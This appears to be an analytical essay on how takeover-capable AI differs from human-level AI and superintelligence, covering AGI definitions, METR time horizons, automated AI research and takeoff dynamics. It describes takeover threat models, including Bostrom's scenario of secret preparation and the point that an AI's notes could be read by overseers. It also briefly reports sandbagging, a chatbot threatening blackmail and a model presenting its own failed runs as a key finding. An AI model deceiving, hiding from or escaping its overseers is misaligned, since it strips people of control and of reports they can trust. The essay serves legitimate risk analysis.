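# How the capabilities needed for AI takeover differ from human-level AI and superintelligence

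## The question and the background it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, whether or not anyone dies. People usually discuss it alongside human-level AI, which would match humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. These three milestones involve different abilities, though people often speak as if they would arrive together and a forecast of one were a forecast of the rest. It isn't obvious whether a system that could seize control would have to be as good as humans at everything, far better than humans, or neither.

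### The classic chain

The habit of treating the milestones as one goes back at least to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Shorter quotations tend to omit that condition.

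Good's machine is already more capable than every human when the explosion starts. Later writers described explosions that start with less capable systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a system a "seed AI", meaning one that can work on its own design. Human programmers do most of the improving at first. At some point the system becomes better at AI design than they are, and from then on each improvement makes the next one easier. In his scenario, the system becomes superintelligent, prepares in secret while it is still vulnerable, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. Bostrom thought AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, perhaps without even slowing down at human level.

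In the classic argument, human-level AI soon improves itself into superintelligence, and superintelligence takes over. This argument still appears in introductory material. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, calls superintelligence by far the highest bar among the milestones it lists, but says AI may reach it shortly after the others because of an intelligence explosion.

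This picture merges the three thresholds into one through three assumptions, none of which follows from the definitions. The first is that every gain in ability arrives faster than the last. If so, the time between the first link in the chain and the final one could be too short for anyone to do much with, and a person asking when to worry can treat the date of human-level AI as the date of all three. The second is that the same system passes all three thresholds. The third is that intelligence is a single quantity, like height, so that a system high enough on the scale can do whatever a lower one can. Someone who expected slow progress, or many systems with different strengths, could accept every definition and still expect the milestones to arrive years apart.

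Worry about takeover does not depend on rapid self-improvement either. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) puts less weight on it. The argument starts from systems with "advanced capability", which outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, but need not do so at every task. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what gaining power over humans would bring about.

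### Agents and copies

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that developers adjust during training until the model performs well. Producing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. Developers can make it into an AI agent, a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight, by adding software that connects it to tools. The model proposes an action, such as running code or opening a web page, and the software carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it.

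For example, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. Mollick could find no public instructions for this. From that single request, the agent studied the keyboard's software, figured out how to light individual keys and detect joystick movements, and wrote six playable games.

A model's weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies as their chips allow. Each copy works separately and has the full skill of the original. A model has to be trained only once, and each further copy needs only the computing power to run it, whereas a second surgeon takes as long to train as the first. Carlsmith notes that people can duplicate and edit artificial systems much more easily than brains, and can also move information between them more easily.

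Copies can also divide up a job. When Mollick had Claude rebuild a hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Claude assigned some agents to criticise every word and others to check claims against the sources. So a question about how capable "the AI" is may be about one copy working alone or thousands working together, and the answers can be quite different.

### Thresholds, and the difference between can and would

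A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI system first becomes able to do a specified thing. The system may improve smoothly as it crosses the threshold, even though what people can use it for changes suddenly.

The research group Epoch AI found that a model can come close to the standard for a task and still not be good enough to take it over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and scored the results against the standard for employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart on the first try most of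 the time, so Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch could identify the crossing because it had a clear task and a marking scheme, and dangerous abilities rarely come with either. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is still hard to tell at what level a model becomes likely enough to undermine human control that safeguards should be mandatory. Even with an agreed level, it is hard to know when a model has reached it, because separate abilities may combine in ways that researchers don't yet understand.

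The danger also depends on a system's propensity, which is what it tends to do rather than what it can do. In the context of control, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes propensity as how often, and why, AI systems use the capabilities that could undermine control.

An experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe illustrates the distinction. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still find its way around, but it had learned the wrong goal, which was to reach a location rather than the coin. A system can also show an alarming tendency without having the capability to act on it. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, though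 it had no evident means of carrying out the threat.

Researchers don't always separate capabilities from propensities in practice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticizes the evidence on both as scattered, and many tests for reporting a performance score without linking it to the risk of losing control. Tests also record only what a system did, so they underestimate a system that performs below its real ability. Researchers call this sandbagging.

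What an AI system can do also depends on its circumstances. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A system is capable of takeover if it would succeed when it tried. Whether it would try depends on its propensities, so a system could be capable of takeover and never attempt it.

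### Uneven capabilities

The chain treats intelligence as one quantity, which fits real systems badly. Good himself gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and humans the advantage in imagination. That division has shifted a lot since, but AI systems still have a very different profile of abilities from people, which researchers often call "jagged". According to AISafety.info, AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks and still weaker than humans at others before it is at least human-level at every task.

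One example of the high end is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof working with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day, volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed that it proves the right statement and run it through several independent checkers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the result as correct.

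In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) asks whether the proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. If intelligence were a single scale, the answer would be yes, because a system that could help solve a problem this big would also be highly capable at everything else. But the proof was partly human work, which complicates the answer. According to a Quanta Magazine comparison cited in *No. 035*, a digest of news about AI in science (Torres, 2026), Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Together, the two cases leave little doubt that AI is very strong at mathematics, with or without an expert guiding it.

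AI models trail researchers at a task that looks much easier, choosing the better of two research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers would pick the same winner an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in the August test, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically hard to distinguish from chance.

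With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the best model and the humans is more than ten points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions but got only about four of the other 18 right, so its weakness may be narrower than its overall score suggests. The benchmark also measures agreement with human experts, who could be wrong about which research would produce good results.

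Epoch found similar results on broader work. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Hong's (2026) follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, covered six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard for Epoch's employees.

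The pattern may be partly due to some work being much easier to check. A proof checker gives a definite yes or no, which helps both to train a model and to catch its mistakes. No such check exists for whether a research direction is worth a year of someone's time. Hong and colleagues also found models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that involve judgment. But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gave Fable 5.2 an open-ended request to launch a business and got a plan that would have been impressive from a team of MBA students. The same model's first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and the model did not identify the problem until Mollick complained.

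For the classic chain, the trouble with such a profile is that "human-level" could describe its average without describing any particular task. Separating the abilities that the chain runs together, and giving its middle link a name of its own, leaves four thresholds:

- Human-level AI matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks, and any claim about it has to state which humans and which tasks.
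- Automated AI research is AI research and development that continues at a useful pace with little or no human work.
- Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Takeover-capable AI would probably succeed if it tried to take over, given its numbers, its access and the defences it faces.

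## Human-level performance: which humans, which tasks

Calling an AI system human-level means comparing it with some group of people on some set of tasks, and changing the group or the tasks can change the result. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company unveiling a human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorize a phone number. When a customer complains, the company replies that most people can't do those things either. That reply is fair only if the standard is a typical person rather than, for example, an accountant.

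*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, part of the AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives two reasons why "human-level" is hard to define. People differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, so there is no single human level to reach. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system would not reach a fixed human level on all of them at once.

### Definitions of AGI

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the best-known definitions of AGI describe quite different systems. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This ties AGI to something people care about, but it is unclear whether "most" refers to hours worked, wages or kinds of job. The definition also gives little weight to skills that would help an AI seize control but have a small market, such as evading surveillance.

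OpenAI has used other measures too. Its contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion for OpenAI, according to leaked documents mentioned in *Keep the Future Human*. This definition measures income rather than capability, so a mediocre product with a billion customers might qualify. OpenAI also has an internal roadmap with five levels, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organization. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) points out that even a system at the top level could be a tool with no persistent identity.

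In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the Levels of AGI, which rate a system on how well it performs and how broad its abilities are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, gives the cut-offs for general systems. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. By this standard, the systems of about 2024 were "Emerging", the level below Competent. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, counts as a narrow Virtuoso.

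The word "skilled" makes even the Competent level demanding. Very few people could match the median translator, the median programmer and the median tax adviser, and a Competent system has to do that across most tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the levels depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. A general system must also be able to learn new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme has only two categories of breadth, "narrow" and "general", and propose five instead.

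Percentiles also require data on how people perform, which researchers mostly don't have. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing efforts to measure progress lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover the full range of human cognition. It proposes a list of mental faculties an AGI should match, including perception, memory and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

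*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, gets closer to a usable test. Its standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test divides cognition into ten components worth 10% each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. A system needs 100% to count as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information.

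Very different systems can get the same total score. A system with full marks everywhere except a zero for memory would score 90%, and so would one that was slightly weak at everything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for stating exactly which people it uses for comparison, but finds the definition unclear on whether a system passes if it performs well only when someone prompts it. This matters for takeover because a system would have to work without a person setting up each step.

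The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets a much higher bar. Its Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, would equal or beat the leading specialists in almost every kind of mental work, which no person comes close to doing. *Keep the Future Human* sets a similar bar for "full" AGI, comparing it to a large group of top experts combined into one mind. Even a TED-AI might be unable to do physical work, which matters for whether AI could keep its own infrastructure running without people.

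Suppose a system did most paid computer work better than the people who do it now, but remembered nothing from one job to the next. It might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter if computer work made up most economically valuable work. On DeepMind's scale it could be Competent or better, depending on how many tasks need memory. It could score at most 90% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it would not be AGI by their definition. It would not be a TED-AI either, because doctors, lawyers and scientists constantly draw on cases they have seen before.

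Yampolskiy takes the word "general" more literally than any of these definitions do. *Human ≠ AGI* calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and argues that humans can't. One argument for this comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that scrambles its million or so fibres in a fixed way. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture.

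Yampolskiy makes a good point about human specialization but takes it too far. Yampolskiy reasons that if AGI can learn everything learnable, it is the same thing as superintelligence, and that this settles the debate over how quickly AI would go from one to the other in favour of a very fast jump. But defining AGI this way only changes the question to how long it takes to get from human-level AI to AGI, and the answer is as uncertain as before.

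### How wording changes forecasts

Wording has a large effect on expert forecasts too. In a 2023 survey, some AI researchers estimated when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their median was 2116.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Perhaps people picture something tidy with a clear end when they hear "task", but everything a nurse or a manager deals with in a year when they hear "occupation". The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach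 a given probability. Because these differences are so large, neither date deserves much weight as a prediction.

More recent forecasts tend to concern narrower milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. That is much sooner than the survey's 2047, but it covers only one profession, so it doesn't directly contradict the survey.

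### METR's time horizon

Another approach is to time people on specific tasks and see how long the tasks have to be before AI starts to fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this with tasks drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI agent would complete in about half of attempts.

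METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures task length. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to complete them as quickly as possible. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. For the remaining tasks, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The AI agent attempts every task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.

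METR then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. The curve can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β were 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task.

The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is also an average, and results vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had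 mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons grew very quickly in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest would be around 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this looked much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 had managed about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, managed about 12. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more, so the set could do little to distinguish the strongest models. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

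METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into about 17 or 92 hours.

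A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for them than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Difficulty therefore increased much less between three minutes and 30 than between 30 minutes and five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So a steady doubling time doesn't show that AI's ability to do harder tasks is improving at a steady rate.

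The choice of tasks is a bigger problem than the statistics, because the tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard. They come with complete instructions, and a computer can score the result. The people METR times know as little about the background as the AI does, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the project might need far less time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

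The November update included some tasks that call for more judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR's tasks and real work is enormous. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to compare the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's scale were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because those estimates are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, but METR's own caveats suggest a gap in this direction.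 A time horizon of a work week doesn't mean that AI can replace an employee for a week.

### When a missing ability is reassuring

All of these measures can reveal things that people do better than AI. But an AI system could be very dangerous before it catches up on everything, because it can reach a goal using different skills from the ones people use and may not need the abilities it lacks.

The standard example is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov almost certainly had a better feel for which positions were promising, but Deep Blue won because it could examine around 200 million positions a second. Someone who had studied world champions to learn what it takes to beat one would have ranked intuition near the top, and would have been wrong about what a machine needed.

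Go programs became far better than the best professionals while keeping a weakness that a good amateur could exploit. A player could slowly surround one of the program's groups with a large loop of stones and capture the group before the program responded to the danger. The programs could not reliably recognize that a group was surrounded, which seems like a basic requirement for playing Go well. They still beat everyone for years because nobody had thought to test them on it.

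An AI's lack of a human ability is reassuring only if the danger depends on that ability and nothing else can take its place. Even if AI has no emotions or doesn't truly understand language, as critics sometimes say, that offers little protection unless an AI would need those abilities to win a struggle for power. Yampolskiy similarly claims that AI could be dangerous if it were better than humans in just "a few strategic domains", but doesn't work out which domains would be enough.

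Chess and Go are limited as evidence because both have fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself. Nobody can rehearse a political crisis that way, so fast search may be a much worse substitute for judgment there. Once people knew about the Go weakness, they could beat a program that had seemed unbeatable, and humans might likewise find a fatal weakness in an AI that was trying to take over. But researchers found the Go weakness by training another program to attack a fixed copy of the Go program over many games. People facing a real takeover attempt would not get that many tries, although developers can look for weaknesses in copies of a model beforehand.

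The argument doesn't imply that human-level AI is dangerous by default either. A single system that matched an ordinary person at everything would be about as likely as an ordinary person to take over the world. Any threat it posed would come from the ways it differed from a person, such as its speed or the number of copies.

Learning on the job is a harder test for the argument than emotions are, because it plainly matters for getting things done. New employees often become much more useful over their first year as they learn which colleague to ask, which rules people ignore and which mistakes the company has already made. A model whose weights stay fixed after training doesn't pick up this knowledge in the same way. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage suggests that the deficit was severe in 2025.

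Developers can partly make up for this missing memory with software. An agent can write notes to itself, search records of earlier work, or read a long history before it starts. GPT-5 completed about half of METR's two-hour tasks despite its score of zero, so a system can do substantial work without this kind of memory. But METR's tasks are self-contained, and memory should matter least for tasks like these. They provide little evidence about whether notes could replace a year of experience.

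Weak memory seems like a real obstacle to a long, secret takeover attempt and a much smaller one to a quick attempt. A plan that took only days, or that many agents could carry out in separate pieces, might need little more than good notes. A campaign lasting years, against people who kept changing their defences, would depend much more on learning from experience. Notes are also risky for an AI with something to hide, since people can read, alter or delete them. This obstacle would shrink if developers found a way for models to keep learning after training, even if those models were still below human level at other things.

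## Automating AI research: the threshold for rapid progress

Automated AI research and development (R&D) should have its own threshold because a system that fell well short of human-level AI could still do much of the work that produces better AI. That work involves writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next, and it doesn't require skill at nursing, negotiating or law. The better AI might then have the abilities that the first system lacked.

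An AI system wouldn't have to be a great researcher to speed up AI research a lot. Much current AI progress comes from research that needs few clever ideas, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). Very fast engineers with mediocre judgment would greatly accelerate that kind of research. AIs might resemble such engineers if their judgment were moderately better than it was in early 2026. They would work alone for months at a time while people supplied the ideas.

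A human-level system, however, might not speed up AI research much. The median skilled adult is not an AI researcher, so a system at that level across most tasks could be much worse at research than current researchers. It might also cost more to run than a researcher's salary, or work no faster than a person. Even if copies were cheap, adding more would bring diminishing returns, because they would have to coordinate with each other and share the same chips for their experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, doubts that Anthropic could have matched its recent speed-up by hiring any number of people. An AI that was only as good and as fast as a new hire would run into the same limit.

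### Milestones on the way to automated research

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the skills behind AI software research into coding and "research taste", which is the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from them. Better coding lets a project run its experiments sooner, and better taste makes each experiment worth more. The model has three milestones for AI research:

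- An automated coder (AC) can do all of a project's coding and replace its entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also has research taste equal to that of the top human researcher, so it can fully automate AI R&D.
- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is further above the project's top human researcher than that person is above the median one. The gap is twice as large.

If the median researcher scored 100 on some scale of research ability and the best scored 130, a SIAR would score 190. The word "superhuman" in SAR is slightly misleading, since the system's research taste only has to match the best human's. None of the three has to be any good at work outside AI research. To forecast later milestones, the AI Futures Project converts research ability into general ability, but it describes that step as very rough.

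The project has since defined the earlier milestones by what a company would choose to give up. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described an AC as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, Lifland and colleagues similarly described a SAR as arriving roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. These definitions are easier to meet than full replacement, because a company could prefer its AI to its engineers even if the engineers still did useful work that the AI couldn't.

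Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, makes this difference explicit by asking how much output a sector would lose without its people, or without AI. AI reaches adequacy when the sector could produce any output without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output.

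Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI working together. If the company would make 2 units without people, its AI is adequate. If it would make 40 without people and 30 without AI, its AI has reached parity. If it would make 105 without people, its AI has reached supremacy. In the parity example, removing people loses 60 units and removing AI loses 70. These losses add up to more than 100 because people and AI make each other more productive.

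Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, so the machines are not even adequate. At the other extreme is chess, where anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible on a given budget would leave people out.

Cotra previously defined full automation of AI R&D as the point at which a leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. That threshold is somewhat higher than parity. Automated AI research has to continue at "a useful pace", which is a less exact threshold but clearly a higher one than adequacy, since a team of agents could reach adequacy while achieving almost nothing.

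In April 2026, Cotra thought AI had probably not reached adequacy at AI research, because agents left to do all the work would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she was far from certain, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Nobody is likely to find out when AI first becomes adequate, because no company would hand over its research to a system that could barely do it.

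Cotra expected research adequacy within a couple of years of April 2026. The median forecast for research parity was early 2030, and Cotra expected research supremacy within a year of that, because parity would mean the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands.

The other three milestones apply the same tests to AI production, which covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including mines, chip factories and power plants. Cotra's median forecast for production parity was mid-2032. Production adequacy would have to come earlier, and production supremacy later. The AIs produced by automated research would probably learn new skills, including how to control robots, from far less data, so the remaining work would mostly be building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them.

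The production dates are more doubtful. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that AI might never be able to sustain itself without people, whereas Cotra thinks it will be able to soon. All of the April dates predate METR's study of Anthropic, which Cotra takes as a sign of much shorter timelines.

### When research feeds on itself

Full automation of research would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. If a company automated all of its research but couldn't get any more chips, further progress would have to come from software efficiency, which is how much capability the company gets from a fixed amount of computing power ("compute"). More efficient software would let the company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new gain takes more work than the one before.

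Two numbers describe this contest. Suppose that a tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies the company's research effort by 10^M, and that the next tenfold gain needs 10^β times more accumulated research. The time a step takes is the research it needs divided by the rate at which the company does research. Each step therefore takes

10^β / 10^M = 10^(β−M)

times as long as the last. If M is greater than β, the steps get shorter and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, every step takes the same time and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If M is smaller, progress slows down even though no human is holding it back.

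If β = 2, each tenfold gain needs 100 times as much research as the previous one. With M = 3, each gain makes research 1,000 times faster, so the next one takes a tenth as long. If the first tenfold gain took ten months, the next would take one month and the one after that about three days. Under the formula, an unlimited number of tenfold gains would take a little over 11 months in total. No real system could do that, so M would have to fall or β would have to rise at some point.

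With M = 1, research becomes only ten times faster while the work becomes 100 times greater. If the first step takes ten months, the next tenfold gain would take 100 months (more than eight years), and the one after that 83 years.

The condition determines whether each tenfold gain takes less time than the last, but not how long the first one takes. If M were 1 but the first tenfold gain took only three days, the second would take a month and the third ten months. Efficiency would have risen a thousandfold in 11 months before progress became slow. So a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still improve AI greatly if research were already fast enough when the loop began.

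### What is known about M and β

The AI Futures Project describes the same contest in terms of research taste. In its fastest scenarios, better taste is usually enough to make each doubling of capability faster than the last, even without more chips or better coding. Whether that happens depends on how quickly taste improves (roughly M) and how quickly new ideas become harder to find (β). The project's simulations range from a SAR becoming superintelligent within months to an explosion that stalls until more chips arrive. The range is this wide because little is known about the inputs. The project could base only some of them on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

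Scarce compute for experiments is the main reason to think M might be low. An AI researcher with a promising idea has to test it, often by training a model, and a thousand more researchers with the same chips can't run a thousand times as many tests. A simple way to express this is to assume that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product:

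research = √(labour × experiment compute)

Under that assumption, a tenfold gain in efficiency that only gave the company ten times as many AI researchers would multiply its research by √10, or about 3.2, so M would be one half. If the gain also let each experiment run on a tenth of the compute, M would be 1. Both values are below the example's β of 2. For M to exceed β, the new AI researchers would have to learn much more from each experiment than the old ones did. This explains why the AI Futures Project considers taste so important, and why better coding matters less and less in its model once experiments become the constraint.

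Other parts of the work could become the constraint instead. One participant in an online discussion, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, considers a case where AI gives little help with activities that make up 1% of AI R&D. Even if everything else took no time, progress could be at most 100 times faster. The participant concedes that this is too simple, since excellent choices of experiment could make up for slowness elsewhere. A hundredfold limit is also not very reassuring, because it would allow a century of progress in a year. The argument is stronger if AI gives little help with a larger share of the work, since a share of 10% would lower the limit to tenfold.

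*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Houlden, approaches the question through historical trends. Its main evidence is how much more efficiently AI has reached the same level of performance over time. Such trends are more solid than guesses about research taste, but they come from a period when people did the research. They can show how much harder new ideas have become to find, but are much less informative about what happens when each improvement also improves the researchers. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project prefers to model taste directly. Its approach can also account for a growing supply of chips, but taste is very hard to measure.

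Epoch AI's GATE model and Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model both split software and hardware R&D into many tasks, then estimate how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it. Both models assume that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research. Because automation spreads task by task, progress in these models can speed up before any single AI matches the best researcher.

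Research taste may include skills that improve at different rates. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a model, built with the help of Claude Fable 5.2, in which a researcher needs two skills. The first is picking small experiments whose gains carry over to large training runs. The second is making sure that those gains are real improvements and not just higher scores on whatever the company measures. AI can practise the first skill because the large run soon reveals whether the choice was right. The second is much harder to train.

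If both skills improve at the AI Futures Project's rate of 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, ronbodkin projects that AI will be able to match top experts at nearly all mental work in June 2027. If only the harder skill's rate drops, to 0.5 standard deviations, the date moves 20 months later, to February 2029. The slower rate is ronbodkin's assumption, but it fits the unevenness of current systems.

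### How much AI speeds up research now

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from a study of Anthropic by a small team from METR. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining employee surveys and data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

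The factor of two is uncertain. The team's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, the redactions cover the reasons for thinking AI is the main cause.

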